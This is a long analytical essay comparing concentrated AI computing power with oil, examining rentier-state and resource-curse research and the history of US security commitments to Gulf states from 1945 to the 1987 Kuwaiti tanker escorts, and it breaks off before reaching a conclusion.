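# Would concentrated computing power bring a resource curse and security commitments, as oil did?

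## The claim that computing power is the new oil

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). Companies house these chips by the thousand in data centres, and analysts measure compute in chips or in gigawatts of electricity demand. A gigawatt is about what one large nuclear reactor produces. In 2025 and 2026, a number of analysts and officials called compute the new oil. They meant that economies and armies now depend on it, as they came to depend on oil in the twentieth century, and that it is concentrated in a few places. If they are right, countries with a great deal of compute should come to resemble countries that had a great deal of oil in how their governments raise revenue and in how much protection and war the resource brings them.

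### How compute reaches its users

AI developers need compute at every stage. They train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, a little at a time. Each adjustment takes arithmetic. Developers also need compute to experiment with new training methods and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and the combination of research and training. OpenAI's chips drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. Because the chips also improved, the company's computing power rose about seventeenfold over the same period.

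Several parties are involved before a chip does any of this work. A designer creates it, most often the American company Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A factory then makes it, and for almost every leading AI chip that factory belongs to one Taiwanese company, TSMC. An operator, typically a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, buys and installs the finished chips and rents out computing time on them. The host, the country or locality where the data centre stands, provides land, electricity and permission to build. Sellers also need an export licence from the United States government before they can ship advanced AI chips to many destinations.

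Some of these steps have far fewer suppliers than others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored each step on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410. The specialised memory in AI chips, which three firms supply, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor, scores 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because only one company makes them.

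Akimitsu adds that each of these inputs is a small part of the cost of the finished product, so a rise in its price hardly matters, and the danger is losing the input altogether. Oil shocks hurt importers largely through higher prices, whereas a compute shock would be more like a factory being unable to get a part.

### Where compute stands and who owns it

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States as of May 2025, and less than 5 per cent of high-performance AI compute in the European Union. The American figure comes from Epoch AI's database of known clusters, which put China's share at 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) reports a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since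 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The two methods are quite different but agree on the American share, which is decent evidence that it is about right. The Chinese share is less certain, partly because of smuggling.

Stanford HAI put the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip of 2022) that could do the same arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new capacity doubles about every nine months.

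Ownership of computing power is separate from its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest. A chip in Abu Dhabi can therefore have an American designer, a Taiwanese maker, an owner in one country and a user in another, and the host may have the least control over it. State oil companies in the Gulf have much more control over their resource. Saudi Aramco, for example, controls Saudi oil from the well to the sale.

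Countries can also compete to host data centres, whereas the location of an oil field is fixed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that construction speed mattered more than cheap power. A one-year delay cost an American site about $543 million over its life, compared with $441 million for a doubling of its electricity price. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranked highest, largely because projects there move fastest. But a year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, and eighteen months of wartime delay would drop the UAE to fourth. The researchers call these results tentative because much of the relevant data is private, but they suggest that a country can lose its advantage in data centres through delay more easily than it can lose an oil reserve.

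Most writers apply the comparison to the Gulf, where computing power is so far mostly planned. In October 2026, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) described the region's pipeline as still almost entirely at the design stage. American firms have a reason to look there because voters at home increasingly object to data centres. A Gallup poll cited in AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed having one in their area. Even Mohammed Soliman, an enthusiast and senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, wrote in December 2025 that the six Gulf monarchies could take only 5 to 10 per cent of new AI chips over the next decade. According to the same report, they account for 28 per cent of the world's crude exports.

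### Who makes the comparison, and what they mean by it

"Compute is the new oil," Soliman told the BBC for *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* (2025). He means this mostly as a commercial comparison, since Gulf oil companies powered the last century's economy and Gulf AI firms want to sell compute to this one's. In his December report, he adds that every country has roads and electricity, while compute is scarce and multiplies the power of whoever controls it. In a 2026 primer for the Middle East Institute, he argued that a region able to offer both cheap oil and competitively priced compute would gain new leverage. Yet he also told the BBC that the AI deals President Trump signed in the Gulf in May 2025 were more about China than about the Gulf. If so, Washington's interest in the region could fade once China is shut out, however much compute the Gulf holds.

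In *Compute Is the New Oil*, a December 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs, Daniel Benaim argued that computing power had joined crude oil as a pillar of the relationship between the United States and the Gulf, and that the Gulf could become the world's third-largest computing hub after the United States and China. Because chips need replacing every few years (how many is disputed), he expects Washington to be able to withhold new shipments if Saudi Arabia or the UAE breaks its terms. That would give the United States the kind of leverage that Arab producers used when they withheld oil in 1973.

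Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, wrote *If Compute is the New Oil* early in 2026, as war with Iran loomed. They say both resources need very large upfront investment, are exposed to export controls and sabotage, and serve both civilian economies and modern armies. They also give the clearest account of one difference, which is that oil has a geographic point of capture while compute has several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres. Nobody can therefore mount an oil-style embargo, though several parties can apply limited pressure. They conclude that American firms would rely on Gulf energy and capital, Gulf states would rely on American technology, and this mutual dependence would bind Washington to a region that its own strategy documents play down.

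In *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Ilan Zalayat (2026) extends the comparison to domestic politics, which the others hardly discuss. He argues that Gulf rulers want AI revenue to replace oil revenue and so preserve their bargain with their citizens. By his account, the world once could not tolerate an interruption in Gulf oil, and the rulers hope it will be equally unable to tolerate one in Gulf data centres, so that the United States will feel obliged to defend them. His account of their hopes is not evidence that Washington sees things the same way.

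American officials have also used this language, in the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains. But the comparison can also be used to argue against building data centers in the Gulf at all. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), by Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, compares selling advanced chips to the region with Russia's sale of Alaska, where oil has since earned the state more than $180 billion. In this comparison, the United States is in Russia's position, about to give away the oil field.

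Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, find the history of oil useful for thinking about AI but note a basic difference. Foreign oil companies signed contracts with governments for access to oil under their land, whereas AI companies sell the resource to the host country. An oil state's income and bargaining power both came from having what the foreign companies lacked. A host that buys its chips abroad has to compete on electricity, land, money or speed, which other places can offer too.

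### Three predictions

The slogan that computing power is the new oil is too loose to test as it stands. It combines at least three predictions, about rentier politics, security commitments and entanglement, and one could be true of a country while the others were false.

Rent is income above what is needed to bring a resource to market. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, including a normal return on the investment, and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents paid from abroad rather than from taxing its own people's work. Zalayat describes a bargain in the Gulf in which the state levies no taxes and provides welfare, subsidies and public jobs, and citizens accept its rule without a share in power. The resource curse is the wider claim that resource wealth tends to make countries less democratic, slower growing or more prone to conflict.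 Scholars still disagree about how far oil had these effects.

For compute, the prediction is that a large share of a government's revenue will come from compute rents that few citizens work to produce. This revenue would appear in public accounts as taxes on operators, land leases or dividends from a state-owned data centre company. The prediction fails if compute supplies only a small part of the budget, or if the profit goes to foreign chip designers and cloud companies instead of the host's treasury. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are harder to judge because they were rentier states long before they bought chips, and a data centre company that depends on oil money would prolong the old pattern. Only income from compute beyond what the state put in counts as evidence for the prediction.

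A security commitment is a formal or implied promise to defend another country. A treaty guarantee is the strongest form, and a partnership label is among the weakest. The prediction is that a patron, meaning an outside power that depends on or invests in the host's resource, will promise or use force because of the host's computing power. Evidence for this would be a new guarantee, air defences sent to cover data centres, or a military response to an attack on them. Evidence against it would be a patron that sells the chips and takes the investment but stays out when the host is attacked.

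It is hard to show that a Gulf state received a security commitment because of its computing power. The United States had bases and oil interests in the Gulf for decades before anyone built an AI cluster there, so a promise made now may have nothing to do with chips. Comparing neighbouring states helps test whether computing power matters. Zalayat reports that Qatar expects to have at most about half a gigawatt of data centre capacity by the end of the decade, while a single planned site in Abu Dhabi is to reach five gigawatts. If computing power brings protection, the UAE should end up with a firmer commitment than Qatar.

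Entanglement means being drawn into a conflict by an alliance, a base or an asset rather than by one's own quarrel. The prediction here is that compute will make its host a target or a party to conflict. Attacks would support this prediction if the enemy singled out data centres and gave their military or economic value as the reason. Incidental damage to a data centre during strikes on the host's airbases or refineries would not support it, nor would a war in which the attackers left the clusters alone. Patrons can become entangled too, and Yacoubian and Zabin fear this could happen to the United States.

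Damage alone proves little, because it is often unclear who caused it and why. Yacoubian and Zabin write that damage to four undersea cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Yemen's Houthi movement was suspected but denied responsibility, and ships there also break cables by dragging their anchors.

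## What oil revenue did to the politics of oil states

The prediction that compute will produce rentier politics is based on a theory about oil. Scholars developed the theory between 1970 and the late 1980s to explain Middle Eastern oil states, which had grown rich without becoming democratic. Others have since tested it on most of the world's countries, with conflicting results.

### The theory of the rentier state

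Early in the twentieth century, "rentier state" meant a European country that lent money to foreign governments. In a 1970 study of Iran, the economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from abroad. Oil was the main example, but Egypt's income from the Suez Canal also counts, since Egypt earns it largely from its location.

The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi made the definition stricter in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). Rent has to dominate the economy, and it has to come from abroad, because rent paid at home depends on a productive domestic economy. Only a few people can be involved in earning the rent, while everyone else distributes or spends it, and the government has to receive most of it directly. A tourist economy doesn't qualify if most people work in tourism, even if it depends on a natural asset such as a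 coastline. By Beblawi's figures, the Arab oil states of the 1980s easily met this definition. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports, while 2 to 3 per cent of the workforce produced and distributed it.

Much of the theory concerns taxes. Many historians trace parliaments in England and France to kings who needed to tax their subjects and had to bargain with them. A ruler with oil revenue can avoid this bargaining. Beblawi describes an oil state's budget as one-sided, a promise to spend with almost no taxes, and he thinks citizens who pay no taxes demand less of a say in government.

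*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) reviews case studies that disagree on this point. Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchant families. Jordan relied partly on foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad, and Laurie Brand found that a fall in both during the 1980s brought more pressure for representation. But John Waterbury saw little sign that taxes had ever led to demands for democracy in the Middle East. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but these had not turned into campaigns for the vote.

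Rulers can also use oil revenue to buy consent. Beblawi's main example is Kuwait, where Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim began in the early 1950s to buy land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Qatar and the UAE later copied him. Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one, and the law required foreign companies to sell through local agents, which gave merchants an income for lending their names. When the government reserved shares in new companies for each Kuwaiti, people who did not want theirs sold the entitlement to others. People who receive income in these ways have much more reason to compete for the ruler's favour than to organise against him.

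Scholars disagree about how deliberately oil states weakened independent institutions and business. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s set out to destroy independent civil institutions and replace them with their own. Ruth First, writing about Libya, thought the state had no consistent policy against a business class but left it little room to grow.

Repression is a simpler mechanism, since oil money pays for soldiers and police. Theda Skocpol pointed to the Shah of Iran, who spent much of his oil income on the military but still lost power in 1979. John Clark pointed to the Republic of Congo, whose government used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a presidential guard.

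Oil can also affect politics indirectly, by damaging other industries. Foreigners pay for oil in dollars, and the government spends much of that money at home. The extra demand pushes up wages and prices, or the exchange rate, so local farmers and manufacturers have higher costs than their competitors abroad. They lose export orders and cut jobs, and the country misses out on skills it would have gained from manufacturing. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the Netherlands' experience with natural gas. *Natural Resources* (Van der Ploeg 2011) lists it among the possible reasons why some resource-rich countries do badly. If Dutch disease keeps people out of factory and office work, it may also deprive them of the skills and independence that help workers bargain with a government. Ross calls this the modernisation effect.

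### Ross's test on 113 countries

Until 2001, most of the evidence for the theory came from case studies of the Middle East. Almost every government there was authoritarian, so researchers could not tell whether the cause was oil, religion, colonial history or something else. Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 (a perfect autocracy) to 10 (a full democracy) and tested whether its fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies), the country's earlier score and the year.

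Each additional percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower on a ten-point scale. In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 per cent of GDP, that amounts to a loss of roughly 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. For a hypothetical country of twenty million people that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year, Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points over five years if income per person starts at $800, but only 0.16 points if it starts at $8,000.

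He then tested the result by allowing separately for the Arabian Peninsula. This cut the estimated oil effect by about 60 per cent, which suggests that much of the original estimate reflected something particular to the Gulf monarchies, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and pays most of its income to private owners.

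The tests of the mechanisms were less convincing. If oil hurts democracy by keeping taxes low, controlling for taxes should shrink oil's apparent effect. It shrank by 17 per cent, but the effect of taxes faded within two or three years. Controlling for government spending shrank oil's apparent effect by 7 per cent and controlling for military spending by 6 per cent, while controlling for the number of soldiers slightly increased it. Ross calls these results suggestive, and they leave most of the link between oil and autocracy unexplained.

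Ross reports a more serious difficulty in a footnote to the article. He also ran the model with fixed effects, which essentially compares each country only with itself at other times and so removes the influence of anything lasting about its history or culture. Oil was no longer significant, and almost none of the other variables were either. His result therefore rested largely on differences between countries, and countries with a lot of oil may differ from the rest in many other ways.

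### The dispute over countries' long histories

A country might have both a dictator and an oil-dependent economy because of something older, such as a weak state that never encouraged other industries. To rule this out, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) to examine whether each country's politics changed as its resource income rose and fell.

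Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) first looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose in only eight of them. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo then ran a fixed-effects model on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 and found a slightly positive link between oil income and democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

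Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, went back to the same data. They first objected that most of the period was a poor test of the theory, which is about states that live on rents, because few oil states collected enough rent to qualify before the 1970s. No country produced any oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced as much as $100 worth per person (in 2007 dollars). For decades after that, seven large Western companies controlled most of the trade and kept most of the rent from oil produced in poorer countries. Governments took over in the 1970s, by seizing the companies' assets or by forcing them to accept new contracts. By one estimate they cite, the producing governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

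They also objected to the comparison. Many oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence against a curse. But countries without oil were democratising much faster at the time, so oil may have slowed the oil countries' progress. The table gives the yearly likelihood of a transition to democracy, in per cent, for countries grouped by the value of the oil and gas they produced per person.

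| Period | Under $100 | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

Before 1980, oil made no visible difference to a country's chance of becoming democratic. Afterwards, countries with little oil democratised at twice their earlier rate, while those with more than $100 of oil income per person democratised at about the same rate as before. The yearly chance was 3.51 per cent for countries with little oil, or about one in two over twenty years, and 0.74 per cent for the oil states, or about one in seven. Oil states did not become more authoritarian in this period, but their rulers survived a wave of democratisation that removed many others.

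Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil on democracy change around 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's model, with fixed effects included, and found that it turned negative in the later years. The size of this effect is less certain. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Among authoritarian oil producers after 1984, oil accounts for about 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores, and other factors account for most of it.

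Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. Their break falls at about the same time in every country, so anything else that changed around 1980 could be responsible, such as the oil price shocks or foreign support for particular rulers. A sharper test would check whether democracy became less likely in each country after its own nationalisation. They decided against this because nationalisation often took five or ten years and they had no reliable data on it. Their explanation fits the timing better than Haber and Menaldo's conclusion does, but it remains a hypothesis.

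Latin America is an exception to the pattern. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, an essay in Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that the region's oil-rich countries had on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Dunning's explanation is that rich families in very unequal countries fear that voters will tax them heavily, and have less reason to back a coup if the government can spend oil money instead. If he is right, low taxes can help either a democracy or a monarchy survive, depending on the country.

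In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), Ross reviewed the hundreds of studies that had followed his own and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, makes violent conflict more likely in poor and middle-income countries. This conclusion is narrower than his 2001 claim that oil makes countries less democratic, and the evidence supports it better. It is still unclear whether oil endangers established democracies, a question Ariel Paz-Sawicki and Lior Herman took up in *Environmental Politics* in August 2026.

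### Oil and economic growth

*Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner, 1995) made the claim that natural resources slow growth widely known. It compared countries' resource exports in 1971, as a share of GDP, with their economic growth over the next 18 years. Countries with a high share tended to grow more slowly, even after allowing for initial income, trade policy, investment and the efficiency of government. Sachs and Warner's 2001 paper, *The curse of natural resources*, found that geography and climate did little to explain the result. It also found that resource-rich countries tended to have high prices and to miss out on export-led growth, as one would expect from Dutch disease.

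The ratio of resource exports to GDP is a flawed measure of oil wealth, since it can be high because a country has a lot of oil or because it has little else. Brunnschweiler and Bulte's 2008 paper, *The resource curse revisited and revised*, called this ratio dependence and the underground wealth abundance. It found that dependence had no effect on growth once the analysis allowed for the causes of dependence, and that abundance was associated with faster growth and better institutions. On this view, as The Broker's *The resource curse hype* explains it, badly run countries attract little investment, so they grow slowly and keep exporting raw materials because nothing else has developed. Dependence on oil would then be a symptom of bad government and do little to cause it.

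Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The pungent smell of "red herrings"*, found serious faults in that work. The World Bank had estimated countries' underground wealth from their current rents, so the measure of abundance depended partly on how well each country ran its industry. They also found an error in the data and several problems with the statistical method. Their criticism weakens the claim that resources help growth, but it does not show that Sachs and Warner's original measure was sound.

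*Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) collected 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40 per cent of the studies found that resources slowed growth, 40 per cent found no effect and 20 per cent found that resources helped. The researchers found weak overall support for a curse after allowing for differences in method and for journals' preference for striking results. In an earlier version of the analysis, they found that one of the choices that best explained the disagreement was whether a study let the effect of resources depend on the quality of a country's institutions.

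In *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, the Norwegian economists Mehlum, Moene and Torvik distinguish "grabber friendly" institutions from "producer friendly" ones. Where courts are weak and officials take bribes, an ambitious person may do better by chasing a share of the oil money than by starting a business, and every new oil field draws more talented people into the chase. Where the law protects businesses and makes grabbing hard, the same money raises demand for what businesses sell. Building on Sachs and Warner's work, Mehlum and colleagues found that resources lowered national income under grabber friendly institutions and raised it under producer friendly ones.

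A companion paper, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), discusses whether resources also change institutions. If oil money further weakens courts and ministries that are already weak, a badly governed country suffers twice. Brunnschweiler and Bulte found instead that resource wealth went with better institutions. Researchers have not settled this question, which matters a good deal because a country with merely adequate institutions could end up either gaining or losing from its resources.

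### Norway and Nigeria

In the mid-1990s Norway pumped more oil than Nigeria and had about one twenty-fifth of its population, yet Nigeria's economy depended more on oil. In Ross's figures for that decade, fuel exports came to 45 per cent of GDP in Nigeria and 13 per cent in Norway, because Norwegians also earned a good living from other things.

Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for generations when it began to produce oil in 1971, and its civil service already knew how to tax companies and regulate industry. The state took most of the oil rent, as the Gulf states did. It later put the money into a fund that invests abroad, which eases pressure on the currency, and Norwegians went on paying high taxes. Ross's average estimate implies that exports on Norway's scale would lower a country's democracy score by about half a point on a ten-point scale, but Norway has kept the top score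 throughout.

Nigeria became independent in 1960, two years after its first oil exports, and soldiers seized power in 1966. Military governments ruled for most of the next 33 years, and whoever controlled the central government controlled the oil money. Oil income was still modest at the time of the first coup, so it can hardly explain why military rule began, but it later made holding power far more valuable. Both governments collected large rents from an industry that employed few people, and they differed most in the constraints they already faced when the money arrived.

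### The conditions for a curse

The best evidence for a political curse comes from authoritarian countries where oil income is large relative to the population. Andersen and Ross found the widest gap among countries that produced more than $500 worth of oil and gas per person a year (roughly $800 in today's money), or about $8 billion in today's money for a country of ten million. This is the value of production, so the rent would be somewhat smaller. A resource that brings in much less might still enrich a few officials, but these studies give little reason to expect it to keep a government in power.

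For oil to hinder democracy, the state also has to capture the money. Oil had no visible effect on democratic transitions while foreign companies kept most of the rent, and the effect appeared after governments took over. Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal similarly argue in *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), a study of former Soviet republics, that oil does harm only if the state dominates the industry. State control is dangerous mainly where nobody can hold the state to account. Norway's government, for example, also collects most of the rent, but without such harm.

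Weak institutions at the time the oil money arrives are the most important condition for a resource curse. Studies of growth and of democracy both support this, though they use different methods. Andersen and Ross note that, in several studies, oil income keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies.

The evidence is thinnest on whether the industry must also employ few workers. Beblawi included this in his definition of a rentier state, and it fits Ross's finding that farm exports do no harm. But farming also produces little rent and pays private owners, so comparing it with oil cannot isolate the effect of the number of jobs. Mining is a better test, since copper and diamonds can bring governments large rents with few miners. In 2001 Ross found that minerals hurt democracy about as much as oil did. Later studies found the effect for oil alone,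 so a resource can share several of oil's economic features without having the same effect on politics.

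## The United States and Gulf oil, 1945 to 2019

In the twentieth century the United States never signed a treaty obliging it to defend any Gulf monarchy, but it sent more than half a million troops to the region in 1990 and 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Analysts who expect countries that host computing power to gain protection usually have this history in mind. The US commitment grew over four decades through private letters, arms sales and one presidential speech, and US actions in a crisis often differed from earlier promises.

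### The 1945 meeting and Truman's letter

On 14 February 1945 President Franklin Roosevelt met King Abdul Aziz ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, aboard the American warship Quincy in Egypt. According to the usual story, they agreed that America would protect the kingdom in return for its oil. Jadaliyya, which published a sceptical account of this story, noted that photographs of the two men hang in the Saudi embassy in Washington.

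The State Department's record, *Roosevelt-Ibn Saud meeting* (1945), contains no deal to trade American protection for Saudi oil. The two men discussed Jewish refugees and Palestine, French demands on Syria and Lebanon, and irrigation. Roosevelt promised to do nothing to help the Jews against the Arabs, and to support Syrian and Lebanese independence by means short of force. He made no promise to defend Saudi Arabia, and nobody mentioned oil. The French historian Henry Laurens (2016), in *Washington, Riyadh and the legend of the Quincy Pact*, calls the pact an urban legend. He thinks oil did not come up because an American company had already held the Saudi concession, the right to look for and sell the country's oil, since 1933.

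Brookings' *Kings and Presidents* (2017) gives the opposite reading, that Roosevelt went to the meeting to trade security guarantees for access to oil. He may well have hoped for such a bargain, but he kept that hope to himself, so it committed nobody. The king evidently did not believe he had a guarantee, because he kept asking for one.

Oil does appear in a document from four months later. In March 1945 American commanders wanted an airfield at Dhahran, beside the Saudi oil fields, to shorten the air route to the war with Japan. By June their plans had changed, and the War Department doubted that military need alone would justify the cost. In the State Department's *Memorandum by The Acting Secretary of State to President Truman* (1945), Joseph Grew, the acting secretary, urged Truman to build it anyway. He argued first that an American company held the rights to what promised to be some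 of the world's most valuable oil fields, and that a visible American interest would make the kingdom safer while the company invested. He also warned that cancelling would add to the king's doubts about how far he could rely on the United States. Truman approved the airfield within days.

In 1946 King Abdul Aziz of Saudi Arabia asked whether the United States would send aircraft or other military help in an emergency, because he feared that the new United Nations would act too slowly (State Department, 1946). He received his first written assurance from the president in a secret letter that Truman signed on 31 October 1950. Truman wrote that the United States was interested in preserving Saudi independence and territory, and that any threat to the kingdom would be "a matter of immediate concern to the United States" (*President Truman to King Abdul Aziz Ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia*, 1950).

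Truman's letter to the king did not mention force or oil, and the Senate never voted on it. Truman wrote about fighting communism and praised American enterprise in the kingdom. His officials wanted the king to have the letter before they began negotiating a new agreement on the Dhahran airfield, so it was partly meant to secure the base. Usman Abass's *The Saudi-U.S. Alliance and the Modern Middle East* dates the "oil for security" arrangement to the 1950s, which fits these documents better than 1945 does.

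President Eisenhower confirmed Truman's assurances in a later letter, also among the State Department records. Saudi Arabia soon tried to rely on them in a dispute over desert territory with Gulf rulers whom Britain protected, complaining to Eisenhower that the British had flouted Truman's letter. The United States favoured arbitration. When British-led troops expelled a Saudi force from the disputed Buraimi oasis in 1955, the United States did not fight Britain, its closest ally, over it. The United States did a little more in 1963, when President Kennedy sent eight fighter aircraft after Egypt, which was fighting in Yemen's civil war, bombed Saudi border towns.

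### Plans to disable the oil fields

While Truman was reassuring Ibn Saud, his government was secretly planning to blow up the kingdom's oil installations if the Soviet army invaded. The National Security Council's *NSC 26/2* (1948), which Truman approved in January 1949, set out the policy. Before an enemy could occupy the Saudi fields, Americans would remove or destroy the refinery, the stocks and enough of the other surface equipment to make the rest useless. The council called this a last resort and said that holding the fields would be better.

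The plan depended on the oil companies. They would store demolition materials in the fields in quantities too small to arouse suspicion, and their employees would help use them. An American official at Dhahran would check that the staff had the right training. The council also asked the State Department to study plugging the wells and using radioactive contamination to keep an enemy out. Planners later dropped the idea of contamination.

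Preparations went badly. In Kuwait, technical plans were complete by 1953 but the explosives had not yet left the United States, and in Qatar the oil company lacked the staff to draw up a plan, according to a progress report in the Eisenhower Library (1953). The companies feared that the host governments would find out and cancel their concessions. Aramco, the American-owned company that pumped Saudi oil, refused in early 1952 to continue planning in the field unless the Saudi government knew and agreed. In the State Department's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953), officials admitted that they could not assume the plans were up to date or that enough trained technicians remained to carry them out.

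The aim also changed. *NSC 176*, a 1953 draft policy of the National Security Council, put less weight on keeping the oil from the Soviets, who probably could not have used it for their wider war effort, than on conserving it for the West to use later. In 1957 Eisenhower adopted a new policy that stressed plugging the wells and relied on the armed forces instead of saboteurs, as IranWire reported from documents that the journalist Steve Everly had found. In 1955 and 1956 Britain's military chiefs had discussed using nuclear weapons on Iran's oil facilities, because Britain had no company staff there to disable them after Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, and too few aircraft to destroy them all with ordinary bombs.

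The planners never told the host governments, according to IranWire, though it is unclear whether the Saudi kings found out. Some version of the plans remained in place at least until the Kennedy years, according to Unredacted's *Britain considered nuking Middle East oil fields if USSR invaded, documents show* (2016). The plans are evidence against the view that a valuable resource makes its host safe. The United States wanted to keep the oil out of Soviet hands, which it could do by defending Saudi Arabia or by wrecking its oil industry. Some Americans have since proposed treating Taiwan's chip factories the same way.

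### Reliance on Iran and Saudi Arabia

Britain was the main military power in the Gulf until 1971. It announced in January 1968 that it would leave, and the United States, which was fighting in Vietnam, did not want to take over. President Nixon chose to arm two large states, Iran and Saudi Arabia, and let them keep order. Officials called them the "twin pillars".

Nixon promised weapons and support but no American troops. In 1969 he had announced that allies under threat would in most cases have to supply their own soldiers. In 1972 he privately agreed to sell the Shah of Iran almost any non-nuclear weapon he wanted, and Iran ordered some $16 billion worth over the next five years. Saudi Arabia had a much smaller army and bought mostly training and construction.

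The United States itself needed little Gulf oil at this time. Until 1973 it imported oil mainly from Venezuela and Canada, as Marino Auffant points out in *Globalizing Oil, Unleashing Capital* (2022). The big customers for Gulf oil were Western Europe and Japan. American policy in the Gulf therefore began as a way to keep allies supplied, not simply to meet American import needs.

In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States because of its support for Israel in that month's war. Saudi Arabia, one of the two pillars, joined them. The price of oil roughly quadrupled by January. According to Business Recorder's account of British files released later, British intelligence agencies believed the Americans were ready to take military action to prevent further cuts. No attack followed, and in 1974 the United States signed a new agreement with Saudi Arabia on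 economic and military cooperation, which left the two countries with closer ties than before the embargo.

Nixon's policy lost its other pillar in early 1979, when a revolution overthrew the Shah of Iran. The Shah's army, the policy's main result, passed to a government hostile to the United States. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Iran's neighbour.

### The Carter Doctrine and the tanker escorts

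President Jimmy Carter responded in his State of the Union address on 23 January 1980. He said that the United States would treat an attempt by any outside force to gain control of the Gulf as an assault on its vital interests, and would repel it "by any means necessary, including military force". The reason he gave was that the region held more than two-thirds of the world's exportable oil. His pledge, the first public American promise to fight for the Gulf, became known as the Carter Doctrine.

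Carter made this pledge in a speech. No Gulf state had signed an agreement to it, and Congress had not approved it. It was also fairly narrow, because "outside force" meant the Soviet Union and did not cover an Iranian attack on Kuwait or a revolution in Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan went further in October 1981, when he said that the United States would not allow Saudi Arabia to become another Iran. Carter did not have the forces to act on his pledge when he made it. In the spring of 1980 he set up a rapid deployment force, which in 1983 became Central Command, the American military headquarters for the region.

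Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and both sides later attacked oil tankers. Iran attacked Kuwait's because Kuwait was helping to pay for Iraq's war. Kuwait asked the United States and the Soviet Union for help at about the same time. The Soviet Union leased it three tankers, and in 1987 the Reagan administration agreed to register eleven Kuwaiti tankers as American ships so that the US Navy could escort them as it would any other American vessel. The agreement did not extend to defending Kuwait's territory.

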